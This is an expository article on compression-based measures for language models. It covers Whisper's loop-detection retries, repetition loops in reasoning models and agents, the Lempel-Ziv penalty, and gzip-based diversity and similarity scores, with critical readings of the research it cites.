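Next-token training minimises average loss, which is lowest when the model reproduces the probabilities in its training data. This objective doesn't require the model to list programs or favour short ones. Zenil and colleagues accept that a network could learn to search for programs anyway, but argue that a low loss doesn't show that it has. They also consider it circular to use a compressor like gzip to demonstrate a model's preference for simplicity, because both may be detecting the same statistical redundancy.

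Wan and Mei argue that lowering a model's loss approximates Solomonoff induction. A trained model, an arithmetic coder and a compressed text together form a program that prints the text, so better compression makes the program shorter, and Solomonoff induction gives shorter programs more weight. Zenil and colleagues reply that this accounts for only one family of programs, and that the rest may matter more. The objection is sound, since it is another form of the rule that a compressed size gives only an upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity, K.

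Their experiments are less decisive. In the first, they gave several predictors 16 bits from each of 48 hidden programs and tested them on the next 64 bits. Context-tree weighting, a statistical method, had a much lower loss on the next bit than a small neural network trained on the same 16 bits, 0.81 against 6.89. But it predicted the continuation no better, with 53.8 percent of bits correct against 54.4 percent, so a predictor can code better without extrapolating better. Methods that searched a list of candidate programs got up to 74.8 percent right, but they had an advantage because the list contained the right answers. The most accurate search method gave every matching candidate equal weight. Weighting by program length reduced accuracy to 65.4 percent, which does not fit well with a theory that favours short programs.

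The second experiment tested 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on streams of the digits 0, 1 and 2. It compared them with the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) code, which predicts each digit from how often it has occurred so far. A mixture of predictors that gives KT a weight of 0.10 assigns every stream at least a tenth of the probability KT does, so its code is at most log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits longer than KT's. After 24 digits, every model exceeded this limit on its worst stream. The best model's code was 4.5 bits longer than KT's, the median model's was 36.5 bits longer and the worst model's was 128 bits longer.

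The 3.32-bit limit depends on the weight of 0.10, which the researchers chose. Solomonoff's mixture would base KT's weight on the length of a program for it, and such a program would probably be much longer than 3.32 bits. Over 256 digits, three of the models settled at 7 to 13 bits behind KT, which is compatible with a mixture that gives KT a smaller weight. Three others kept falling further behind, which is better evidence for Zenil's view, although 256 digits can't show that a gap never stops growing. The scores also ignored any probability a model gave to tokens other than the three digits, which was up to 83 percent for one model.

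In the NCD experiments, models that compressed text three times as far as gzip did not reliably measure shared information better. This result fits Zenil's view and the explanation about unfamiliar joined documents equally well. The correlation with MMLU doesn't favor either one, because a purely statistical predictor of technical prose could also be good at answering multiple-choice questions about it. Zenil and colleagues propose a more direct test, using sequences that statistical methods compress equally well but that come from programs of different complexity. The Wikipedia contests, *Uncheatable Eval* and the NCD experiments all use ordinary text, for which nobody knows the shortest program.

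## Catching repetition loops

Repetition loops are the easiest fault to find with a compressor, because DEFLATE shrinks exact repetition more than anything else. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, has the best-known rule for catching them. OpenAI's hosted version is now a legacy service, according to Real Python, but people still run the open version on their own computers and in dictation programs.

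### Whisper's retries

Whisper handles a recording in windows of 30 seconds. For each window, the software does the following:

1. It writes a transcript at temperature 0, which favours the most probable text.
2. It divides the length of the transcript by its zlib-compressed size.
3. It averages the log probabilities of the tokens.
4. If the ratio is above 2.4 or the average is below −1, it writes a new transcript at temperature 0.2 and checks that one. If necessary, it goes on to 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0.
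5. It keeps the first transcript that passes both checks.

An average log probability of −1 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7. This check catches text with low probability under the model, but a loop usually passes because each repetition makes the next one more probable. In the earlier example, the ten-token sentence averages −2.8 on its own and would fail the check. Written ten times, it averages −0.4 and would pass, so only the compression check would catch the loop.

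Raising the temperature helps because a loop lasts only while the model keeps choosing the most probable token, and one unusual choice can end it. Whisper also uses each window's transcript as context for the next window, which can carry a loop forward. It leaves out this context when the transcript it keeps was generated at a temperature above 0.5.

If all six attempts fail, Whisper keeps the last one, at temperature 1.0, without comparing it with the others (OpenAI, 2022). It drops a window as silent only if the model gives silence a probability above 0.6 and the average log probability is also low. A loop with a high average log probability doesn't meet the second condition, so it stays in the transcript. Whisper stores the compression ratio with each segment, so another program can delete the segments that are still too repetitive.

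This procedure works worst on repetitive songs. If a singer repeats one line for 30 seconds, the correct transcript has a high compression ratio, so Whisper rejects it at every temperature and accepts only a transcript with enough mistakes to lower the ratio. If no attempt has enough mistakes, Whisper keeps the one from temperature 1.0, where mistakes are most likely.

Two details of the code weakened the check further. The first release divided the number of characters, not bytes, by the compressed size in bytes. Cyrillic letters take two bytes each, so a Russian loop with a true ratio of 4 scored only about 2.2 and passed. A later version skipped the retries whenever the probability of silence was above 0.6, even if the text had failed the compression check, so a loop written over background noise could enter the transcript without a retry. OpenAI's *Bugfix* fixed this by letting the silence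 check cancel a retry only when the log probability is low.

The benefit of the retries for ordinary transcripts is unclear. OpenAI's paper on Whisper says that each of its decoding measures lowers the error rate overall, but its table gives identical error rates with and without the retries on all seven test sets. Either the retries changed almost nothing when the software was already comparing several candidate transcripts at temperature 0, or the row is a copying mistake. The retries clearly matter for some recordings. In a test described in the GDELT Project's *Experiments with Whisper ASR model parameters non determinism temperature increment on fallback*, repeated text replaced more than half of a news broadcast when the retries were switched off.

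### Invented sentences that don't repeat

Whisper sometimes writes "Thanks for watching." when nobody has spoken. The sentence has 20 characters and no repeated strings, so its zlib compression ratio is about 0.7, far below the threshold. The ratio rises to about 6.7 when the sentence is written ten times in a row. The compression check catches only the repeated version, because it measures repetition in the text and doesn't use the audio. The log probability check may also miss the single sentence, since a stock phrase from video subtitles can be highly probable.

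Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, ran Whisper's large-v3 model on 301,317 clips without speech, such as animal noises, machinery and silence, so any text it produced was invented. The model produced text for 121,378 clips (40.3 percent), but only 11,049 of those texts (9.1 percent) contained a loop. A perfect loop detector would therefore have missed the other 110,329. After the researchers removed repetitions, "thank you" and "thanks for watching" made up 35 percent of the invented texts.

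The temperature was fixed at 0 in these tests, so Whisper could not retry at a higher temperature. The results show how often the model loops on the tested audio, but not how many loops would remain after retries.

Loops may be a larger share of the errors in recordings that contain speech. When Barański and colleagues added other sounds before or after spoken sentences, they detected errors in 21.1 percent of the files, and 80 percent of those errors involved loops. But they counted only loops and phrases from a fixed list, so they would have missed an invented sentence that wasn't on the list and didn't loop.

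They also compared remedies on speech with added noise. Without any remedy, the word error rate was 104.8 percent (the rate can exceed 100 percent because invented words count as errors). Deleting loops and listed phrases from the transcript reduced it to 17.1 percent. Cutting non-speech sections from the audio before transcription reduced it to 8.0 percent, and using both methods reduced it to 6.5 percent.

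### Longer outputs need another threshold

Whisper's threshold suits transcripts of perhaps 400 characters, or about thirty seconds of English speech. Human-written news articles joined into one file have a compression ratio of about 2.6, so they would fail the same check.

Raising the threshold for long outputs creates the opposite problem, because the check can miss a loop when the good text around it keeps the overall ratio low. Suppose a model writes 60,000 bytes of reasoning, which compress to 20,000, and then repeats a 100-byte sentence sixty times. The loop adds 6,000 bytes to the original but only about 100 to the compressed size, so the ratio rises only from 3.0 to 3.3. The last 2,000 bytes, compressed on their own, have a ratio of about 16.

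A better method is to compress sections of a fixed size and compare each with normal output of the same length. This also lets the software stop a loop soon after it begins, before the model reaches its token limit. But a loop can still go undetected, even in a short section. If 300 bytes of real speech compress to 200 and a 20-byte phrase then occurs ten times, the ratio for all 500 bytes is still only about 2.3.

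### Loops in reasoning models

Loops became a serious problem again with reasoning models, which write many intermediate steps before answering. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open models on problems from AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 consecutive tokens appeared at least 20 times. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1.

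| Model | Looping responses at low temperature |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

OpenThinker3 learned from responses that QwQ-32B wrote, but it looped far more often than QwQ did. It looped in 51 percent of its responses to the hardest problems and 13 percent of its responses to the easiest. Pipis and colleagues conclude that imperfect learning is a major cause, since a perfect copy of QwQ would loop no more than QwQ does.

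The paper gives a simple example of how a language model could get stuck in a loop. Suppose that, at a certain point in a proof, the training text takes the correct next step 80 percent of the time and restates a known fact 20 percent of the time. A small model that can't tell the correct step from nine other plausible ones splits the 80 percent evenly among them, giving each of the ten a probability of 8 percent. Restating the fact is easy to learn, so it keeps its 20 percent. At temperature 0, the model therefore picks the restatement every time it returns to that point.

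A higher temperature lets the model escape the loop, but the correct step still has a probability of only 8 percent. In real models, likewise, loops largely disappeared at high temperatures, but OpenThinker3's responses remained much longer than QwQ's. A retry like Whisper's can therefore end a loop without making the model better at finding the next step.

Newer models loop too. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEER*, applied the same 30-gram rule to programming answers from nine open models, including Qwen3.5-397B. The rule found loops in 2,848 (86.4 percent) of the 3,298 answers that reached the 16,384-token limit. They read the other 450 and found some weaker loops that the rule had missed. They didn't apply the rule to completed answers, so the study gives no false-alarm rate.

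A model often starts looping before it repeats itself word for word. In one response that Pipis and colleagues describe, OpenThinker3 first derived the same fact several times in different ways, and only later began to repeat a single statement. In another, it made a mistake, reached a contradiction, started over and made the same mistake again. A compressor or a phrase counter can miss this kind of loop if the wording changes on each attempt.

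### Agents that repeat actions

Changes in wording are a greater problem with agents, which are models that use tools such as search or a command line. An agent may repeat the same tool call but explain its plan differently each time. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares only actions, and counts a step as looping if the agent repeats an earlier call with identical arguments and gets the same result.

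In one task, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times without marking the server it had found, so all three searches returned the same coordinates. A few repeated calls like these barely change the compression ratio of a long log. A log without loops may also have a high ratio, because tools tend to return results in a fixed format.

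On CodeGym, a set of tasks that require many tool calls, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0 percent of runs when it could read its full history. When the software replaced older steps with a summary to save space, the rate rose to 57.3 percent. Chen and colleagues also removed the record of the latest call from 300 histories, and the share of samples in which the model repeated that call rose from 3.3 to 48.8 percent. Unlike the loops in Whisper, many agent loops therefore occur because the agent no longer has a record of what it has already done.

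Across six Qwen and Gemini models, 59.5 percent of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4 percent of other runs. This doesn't show that loops cause failure, since hard tasks may lead to both. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to prefer the action that had ended a loop over the repeated one. Its loop rate fell from 57.3 to 6.1 percent and it needed about a third as many steps, but its success rate rose only from 25.1 to 25.9 percent. The larger Qwen3-32B also looped less, and its success rate rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent.

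Comparing actions can also produce false alarms. An agent that checks every minute whether a program has finished will get the same "still running" message several times, and waiting may be the right thing to do.

### Counting phrases or compressing text

The 30-gram rule and the compression ratio both detect repeated strings, but they miss different loops. When a loop repeats a passage of p tokens, the same 30-gram appears 20 times only after 30 + 19p tokens. This takes 505 tokens for a 25-token sentence and 9,530 for a 500-token passage. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, the rule can't detect loops that repeat a passage longer than about 860 tokens.

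The phrase counter also misses loops in which a number changes. Suppose an agent writes "Attempt 1 failed, so I will run the tests again." and repeats the sentence with a new number up to attempt 20. Every run of 30 tokens includes at least one attempt number, so no run occurs twice. zlib can still compress the repeated words between the numbers. The table compares the two methods on this text and three others.

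| Text | 30-gram rule | zlib compression ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A 25-token sentence, sixty times after 60,000 bytes of reasoning | Caught | 3.3, compared with 3.0 before the loop |
| A 500-token passage, ten times | Missed | About 18 |
| Twenty numbered attempts | Missed | About 8 |
| The same argument in new words each time | Missed | Close to normal |

The 30-gram rule needs little adjustment for length, because ordinary prose almost never contains the same 30 tokens twenty times, whether it runs to a page or a book. The rule also identifies the repeated phrase, so a person can check it quickly. A compression ratio combines many small repetitions into one number, which helps with numbered attempts but also flags data tables, computer code and forms. For long outputs, it makes sense to use the 30-gram rule as the main alarm and compression of short sections as a second one.

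### Discouraging repetition with Lempel-Ziv code lengths

Software can also discourage a loop while the model is writing, commonly by lowering the scores of tokens that have already occurred. A repetition penalty subtracts a fixed amount, and a frequency penalty subtracts more each time a token recurs. In a long chain of reasoning, the frequency penalty eventually pushes down spaces, full stops and other tokens that the text needs. The text then breaks down, with one token repeating until its penalty is too high and another taking its place.

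*Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) uses an LZ77-style compressor instead. Before each new token, the software looks for the longest match between the latest 32 tokens and the 512 before them. It then calculates how many bits each possible next token would add to the compressed text and adds 0.15 times that number to the model's score for the token.

If l is the length of the match and d its distance, the number of bits for a token that continues the match is

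log₂(1 + (d − l − 1)/(ld)) − 1

This ranges from about 0 for a distant one-token match to nearly −1 for a long match. Other tokens get a larger number, as in these examples for a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

| Possible next token | Bits | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Continues a long match | −1 | −0.15 |
| Last occurred 64 tokens ago, doesn't continue the match | 6 | +0.90 |
| Hasn't occurred in the window | 17 | +2.55 |

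Most of the penalty is therefore effectively a bonus for tokens that haven't occurred recently. The first and last rows differ by 2.7, and since the scores are natural logarithms, this multiplies the odds in favour of the new token by about 15. At temperature 0, the model picks the new token if its original probability was more than a fifteenth of the repeated token's. The penalty is too weak to break a loop once the next repeated token has a probability of 99 percent. It probably works by steering the model away earlier, for example when a restatement has a probability of 20 percent and a new step 8 percent.

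Ginart and colleagues tested the LZ penalty on QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, using AIME and the science questions in GPQA. To detect loops, they looked for text repeated at least 20 times and also used GPT-4o as a judge. With the LZ penalty, loops almost disappeared even at temperature 0, and accuracy stayed about the same. With the repetition penalty, up to about 4 percent of responses still looped at low temperatures, and the frequency penalty did much worse. The LZ penalty slowed a 32-billion-parameter model by 0.03 percent.

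The strength of 0.15 may not suit other models or tasks. In an earlier trial, Ginart and colleagues found that 0.1 was sometimes too low and 0.2 sometimes too high, so the usable range is narrow. GPQA and AIME are also weak tests for harm to useful repetition, because the final answer is a multiple-choice option in GPQA and a whole number in AIME.

Ginart and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may interfere with a request to repeat the letter "a" 100 times. Its effect on a contract is a more practical worry. Suppose a model has just written "the licence holder", and in the next clause it gives "licence" a probability of 99 percent and "permit", which hasn't occurred, 1 percent. The penalty raises the probability of "permit" to about 12 percent. At temperature 0 the model still writes "licence", but at temperature 1 it may write "permit", changing a term that a careful drafter would keep.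 Variable names in code, column labels and quotations carry the same risk. A chorus that returns after more than 544 tokens isn't at risk, because the earlier one has left the window.

### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms if loops are rare. Suppose 1 output in 1,000 contains a loop, and a detector catches 99 percent of loops but also flags 1 percent of good outputs. For 100,000 outputs, the results are:

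| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 outputs with a loop | 99 | 1 |
| 99,900 good outputs | 999 | 98,901 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, or 9 percent, are real. If 30 percent of outputs looped, as with OpenThinker3-1.5B at temperature 0, about 98 percent of the same detector's alarms would be real. A detector that works well on a small model at a low temperature may therefore raise mostly false alarms on a better model.

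The harm from false alarms depends on what the software does after an alarm. A false alarm does little harm if the software tries again and keeps the better of the two outputs, whereas deleting every flagged output would destroy ten good ones for each loop it removed. For automatic deletion, it is worth missing a few more loops to avoid false alarms. A stricter detector that caught 90 percent of loops and flagged 1 good output in 10,000 would raise about 100 alarms, of which 90 would be real.

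## Measuring sameness across many outputs

A model's replies can be very similar to each other even when none of them contains a loop. To measure this similarity, researchers join the replies into one file and compress it, which gives the pooled compression ratio.

Suppose 500 summaries of 600 bytes each compress to 240 bytes each, a ratio of 2.5. If the same 60-byte phrase is added to the start of every summary, each copy after the first adds only about 3 bytes to the compressed file, because gzip stores it as a reference to the previous summary. The ratio rises to 2.7. A phrase that recurs only at gaps longer than gzip's 32 KB window would not raise the ratio.

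The same method can find repeated sentence patterns if the software first replaces each word with a tag for its part of speech. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class". The phrases have almost no words in common, but both have the tags DT JJ NN IN DT JJ NN (determiner, adjective, noun, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun). Joining the tags of all the outputs and compressing them gives the part-of-speech compression ratio. Because there are only 36 tags, this ratio is usually between 5 and 6 even for human writing, so it makes sense to compare it only with other tag ratios.

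### Six models and two news datasets

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, also led by Shaib, compared the pooled ratio with other diversity scores. Six models summarized 500 articles from each of two news datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSUM. The models date from 2023 or earlier and are now outdated, so the results matter for what they show about the scores. In the table, "cut" means the researchers shortened all the texts for each article to the length of the shortest.

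| Text | CNN/DM: average words | Ratio | Tag ratio | Ratio, cut | XSUM: average words | Ratio | Ratio, cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 452 | 2.62 | 5.54 | 2.27 | 310 | 2.51 | 2.16 |
| Article's first three sentences | 76 | 2.37 | 5.50 | 2.27 | 56 | 2.32 | 2.18 |
| Human reference summary | 52 | 2.28 | 5.33 | 2.19 | 21 | 2.28 | 2.23 |
| StableLM | 133 | 2.72 | 5.94 | 2.39 | 109 | 2.75 | 2.34 |
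| Mistral | 115 | 2.50 | 5.62 | 2.32 | 95 | 2.53 | 2.31 |
| Llama-2 | 107 | 2.54 | 5.68 | 2.96 | 102 | 2.63 | 2.35 |
| StableBeluga | 91 | 2.45 | 5.64 | 2.29 | 88 | 2.46 | 2.21 |
| FlanT5 | 64 | 2.45 | 5.61 | 2.29 | 21 | 2.67 | 2.49 |
| GPT-4 | 55 | 2.36 | 5.46 | 2.29 | 62 | 2.39 | 2.21 |

At full length, the CNN/DailyMail articles look more repetitive than the summaries of five of the six models, mainly because longer texts compress further. After truncation, the articles have a lower compression ratio than any model's summaries. The differences between GPT-4, FlanT5 and StableBeluga also disappear.

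Cutting the summaries to equal length raised Llama-2's compression ratio on CNN/DailyMail from 2.54 to 2.96 and lowered every other ratio in the table. It would explain the rise if Llama-2 began many summaries with the same stock opening, because cutting keeps the start of each summary and removes the more varied text that follows. Cutting therefore removes the distortion caused by differences in length but makes the score depend on how texts begin.

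The researchers say that anyone who publishes a diversity score must report the length of the texts with it, and that scores for texts of different lengths aren't meaningfully comparable. They consider cutting texts to a common length impractical for a public leaderboard, since a new model with shorter outputs would force everyone to recompute the old scores. Differences in length can reverse a ranking. Among datasets of instructions for training chatbots, Open Assistant had a higher compression ratio than Dolly at full length (2.89 against 2.58) but a lower one after the researchers controlled for length (2.37 against 2.83).

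A set of essays gave a cleaner comparison because their average lengths were already close, at 370 to 375 words. The compression ratio was 2.90 for essays people wrote alone, 2.94 for those written with GPT-3 and 3.06 for those written with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

The pooled ratio had moderate to high correlations with most scores that count repeated words and phrases. It correlated weakly with only two scores. One was Self-BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences each output shares with the others. The other used BERT embeddings, lists of numbers a neural network assigns to words so that words used in similar ways get similar numbers. The pooled ratio is also much faster to compute than scores that compare every pair of texts, which would have taken an estimated 48 to 800 hours for about 50,000 instructions. The paper recommends reporting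 the pooled ratio, the tag ratio, Self-BLEU and a count of four-word sequences that recur in other outputs.

These correlations show that gzip can replace slower counts of repeated strings, but not that any of the scores measures variety of content. Many of the counts also correlate closely with text length, which makes them correlate with each other. The BERT score was the only one meant to capture meaning, and it ranged only from 0.67 to 0.70 across the CNN/DailyMail texts. The researchers collected no human judgements of diversity. They cite Tevet and Berant, who found that people tend to confuse the variety of a set of texts with its quality.

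### The same point in different words

The pooled ratio counts outputs as varied if they make the same point in different words, like the earlier sentences about the barking dog and the yelping hound. It can also miss a difference in content when the wording is similar. "The council voted to close the library on Elm Street" and "The council voted to save the library on Elm Street" report opposite decisions, but gzip treats them as nearly the same. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) proposes a measure that divides the number of valid outputs with distinct meanings by the total number of outputs.

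A shared format also makes outputs look more similar than they are. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to invent people and give each one's first name, city of birth and occupation in JSON, which labels every value. These repeated labels raise the compression ratio even if every invented person is different.

For data like this, counting is simpler and more informative than compression. In 10,000 attempts, GPT-4o produced only about 255 different first names and 38 different occupations.

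The pooled ratio can also make nonsense look diverse. Shuffling the words in a set of sentences lowers the ratio by breaking up repeated phrases, but *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) points out that people don't consider the shuffled sentences more diverse.

Compression ratios can mislead when researchers use them to draw conclusions about content. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) collected the arguments that models gave for and against actions in moral dilemmas. They grouped the arguments by the value each appealed to, such as privacy, and compressed each group. The values a model preferred tended to have lower ratios, which Nair and Wang interpreted as more diverse arguments. But as they acknowledge, a value that comes up in many different dilemmas collects more varied names and details. This lowers the ratio even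 if the reasoning is always the same. The ratio also depends on how much text each group contains.

### Models that converge on the same ideas

The best-known evidence that models share ideas comes from embeddings. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They embedded every response and measured the similarity between embeddings, where 1 means they point in the same direction. For 79 percent of model-request pairs, the average similarity between a model's own responses was above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

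A compressor would detect some of this sameness. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a product description, and two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a social media page. In other cases, models expressed the same idea in different words. For example, most of them compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the embedding scores had no suitable baseline. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity of responses to unrelated requests, which is close to 0.1. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them scored above 0.8. When Jiang and colleagues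 tested a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61 percent of pairs scored above 0.8. Some convergence therefore remains, but less than the original baseline suggested.

Schaeffer and colleagues counted ideas directly by having a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of 750 responses from 15 newer models and in 90.2 percent of 2,150 responses from the original study. This agreement would barely raise the pooled ratio. Even if every 200-byte response began with the 15-character phrase "Time is a river", a ratio of 2.5 would rise only to about 2.6.

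High agreement on an idea isn't necessarily a flaw in the models, since people have compared time to a river for centuries. Neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one for three requests but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Tieman and Markou compared compression with embeddings as measures of variety in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). They gave 38 models the same 100 requests, sampled 50 responses per request from each model, and measured how much each model's responses differed from one another. Models with more varied responses by normalized compression distance (NCD) also tended to have more variety by embedding distance, with a rank correlation of 0.875. The two measures disagreed on which model was more varied in 115 of the 703 pairs of models.

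This is a closer match than the dog and hound sentences would suggest, but it doesn't show that NCD tracks ideas. Embeddings also respond to wording, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that embedding similarity only modestly predicted whether two responses shared an idea. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) sorts outputs into classes of ideas and measures how evenly they are spread. The correlation between this measure and scores based mainly on wording varied across three datasets, so a wording score that works for one task may not work for another.

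### Compression distances and shared mistakes

Tieman and Markou's main result is the strongest case for comparing models by compression. They asked whether models that write alike also make the same mistakes, which matters when one model checks another's work.

They used PPMd to compute the NCD between two models' first responses, then between their second responses, and so on. They averaged these distances over all the requests. In early trials they had joined all 50 responses before comparing models, but this pushed nearly every distance towards the maximum.

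Normalized compression distance (NCD) also reflects the length of the responses and their mix of characters. To remove this effect, the bytes of each response were shuffled 20 times, and the distance predicted from the shuffled versions was subtracted from the raw distance. The remainder depends on the order of the characters, and therefore on phrases and sentence patterns. For example, two pairs of models had similar raw distances, 0.675 and 0.678. After the adjustment, one pair was closer than its characters predicted, and its responses included two nearly identical one-line titles.

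Model pairs with larger adjusted distances between their open-ended writing chose the same wrong answer less often on ten separate benchmarks. After Tieman and Markou accounted for accuracy and embedding distance, the rank correlation was −0.216 (95 percent interval −0.309 to −0.122), and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. Agreement on wrong answers beyond chance was 0.167 for the closest group of pairs and 0.086 for the most distant. When pairs were grouped by embedding distance instead, agreement was almost the same for the closest group (0.141) and the most distant (0.139).

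Compression therefore showed a relation between the models that embeddings did not show. The relation is weak, since a correlation of −0.216 accounts for about 5 percent of the remaining variation in ranks. Its cause is unknown, but models trained on similar data might pick up both the same phrases and the same mistakes.

The result depends on the shuffling step. With raw NCD, the correlation with shared errors was +0.101 after accounting for accuracy, so pairs that looked more different shared slightly more errors. Using raw NCD to choose independent models could therefore lead to a worse selection.

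Tieman and Markou checked other compressors on a small sample of 16 models and 15 requests. The rank correlation with PPMd's ordering of model pairs was 0.958 for gzip, 0.918 for LZMA and 0.884 for context-tree weighting. But this check used raw distances. They didn't repeat the analysis of shared errors with the other compressors, so it's unknown whether gzip would also predict them.

### Choosing text for diversity

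A diversity score can also serve as a target. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy Law*, used compression to choose 10,000 training examples from a pool of 300,000. Their method, ZIP, works in rounds:

1. It takes the examples with the lowest compression ratios as candidates.
2. It joins each candidate to the examples already chosen and keeps the candidates that give the lowest pooled ratios.
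3. It builds a small batch from these, each time adding the example that keeps the batch's ratio lowest, and adds the batch to the chosen set.

Yin and colleagues then trained two models on the chosen examples and tested them on MT-bench, where another language model scores the answers out of 10.

| Model | Random examples: score | Average tokens | ZIP: score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
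| Mistral-7B | 6.85 | 976 | 7.08 | 543 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.16 | 892 | 7.28 | 470 |

ZIP's examples were little more than half as long as the random ones. Its first step favours short examples whatever they contain, because short texts compress badly. Both methods used the same total number of tokens, so Mistral-7B trained on 10,000 examples with ZIP but only about 5,600 with random choice. The improvement may therefore come from the number or length of the examples rather than their variety. The experiments didn't include a random choice of short examples, which would have helped to separate these explanations, or measure how many topics or ideas the chosen examples covered.

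Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model with a method called DivPO and used the compression ratio only to evaluate it, though *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* cites their paper as a case of optimizing the ratio during decoding. For each request, DivPO collects many responses and sets a quality threshold. It trains the model to prefer the most unusual response above the threshold to the most ordinary one below it. A response can count as unusual because the model gave it a low probability, because it contains rare words, or because another model judged it diverse. A looser threshold lets in more unusual responses.

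They tested this on one-paragraph stories. The usual method in the table, DPO, trains on the best and worst responses.

| Training | Compression ratio | Distinct words | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 2.73 | 766 | 0.161 |
| DPO | 2.84 | 708 | 0.164 |
| DivPO, 1% threshold | 2.83 | 709 | 0.164 |
| DivPO, 30% threshold | 2.65 | 814 | 0.160 |
| DivPO, 50% threshold | 2.51 | 921 | 0.153 |

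The ratio fell as the vocabulary grew, but the loosest threshold also gave the lowest quality. More distinct words don't always mean more ideas. The stories were written from short lists of keywords. DPO's 31 distinct keywords for the title "The Eyes of the World" included "observer", "observation" and "observant". DivPO's 58 included new themes such as "amulet" and "ennui", but also both "prophecy" and "prophetic". The invented people are better evidence that content can become more varied. The number of distinct names, cities and occupations in their descriptions rose from an average of 24 percent of valid outputs to 54 percent with the best version of DivPO.

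Changing the decoding settings had less effect on sentence patterns. When Shaib and colleagues had OLMo-7B generate text freely, raising the temperature from 0.8 to 0.95 lowered the tag ratio from 6.74 to 5.98, which suggests more varied grammar. But the share of texts with at least one of the most common six-tag patterns rose from 71.8 to 75.4 percent. In summaries of film reviews, this share stayed between about 96 and 98 percent at every setting. It had little room to rise, but the number of patterns per word also hardly changed.

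Schaeffer and colleagues tested more directly whether a higher diversity score means more ideas, although their score used embeddings rather than compression. One of their prompts told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Across twelve topics, the number of directions in which the pooled embeddings varied rose from 44 to 120. The effective number of ideas, which gives little weight to rare ones, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and that increase could be due to chance. The most common idea did become less dominant, falling from 48 to about 35 percent of the responses that the labelling model could classify. The share of responses it couldn't classify roughly doubled, so some of the extra diversity may have come from metaphors with no clear idea.

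## Whether machine text compresses more than human text

Two studies from 2026 compressed single documents with gzip and disagreed on whether machine text compresses more than human text. Hadad and colleagues found that it usually does, as one might expect if language models reuse stock phrases. Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, found that it compresses less.

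### Continuations, encyclopedias and posts

Hadad and colleagues took their main comparison from a collection that Reinhart (2025) describes in *Human-AI Parallel Corpus*. The collection contains human texts in six genres: academic papers, news, fiction, podcasts, blogs and scripts. Six models received roughly the first 500 words of each text and wrote the next 500 in the same style. The human version is the passage that actually followed in the original text. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and four versions of Llama 3: two sizes, each with and without instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests.

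Because length affects compression, Hadad and colleagues kept only texts of 466 to 489 words, the range that held the middle half of the human texts. In samples of 1,000 texts per group, machine text had a higher median compression ratio than human text. Its ratios also varied more, with a long tail of very repetitive texts.

They also built texts from 479 words drawn at random from the corpus's vocabulary. These compressed the least, even when common words appeared as often as in real writing. A low compression ratio therefore doesn't indicate a human author, since random words have a lower ratio than human or model writing.

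To track the gap, they compressed the first sentence of each text, then the first two, and so on. After about 20 sentences, the compression ratio kept rising for machine text but levelled off for human text. They conclude that human writing doesn't become more regular as it goes on. But a longer text in the same style normally has a higher ratio, so the flat human curve needs another explanation, which could be that the mix of texts changes. At 20 words per sentence, a 480-word text ends after 24 sentences, so the later averages come increasingly from scripts and other texts with short sentences.

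A second comparison matched 9,279 Wikipedia articles with their counterparts in Grokipedia, where the Grok model has rewritten and expanded them. Grokipedia's articles compressed more. The difference was clear at around 50 sentences and narrowed towards 500. Hadad and colleagues attribute the narrowing to Grok rewriting mainly the opening parts of articles.

The direction reversed on social media, where posts from Moltbook, a network where AI agents write everything, compressed slightly less than Reddit posts. The difference shrank after about 25 sentences. Hadad and colleagues suggest that few regularities build up in short posts, and that prompts for casual conversation make the agents write less regularly.

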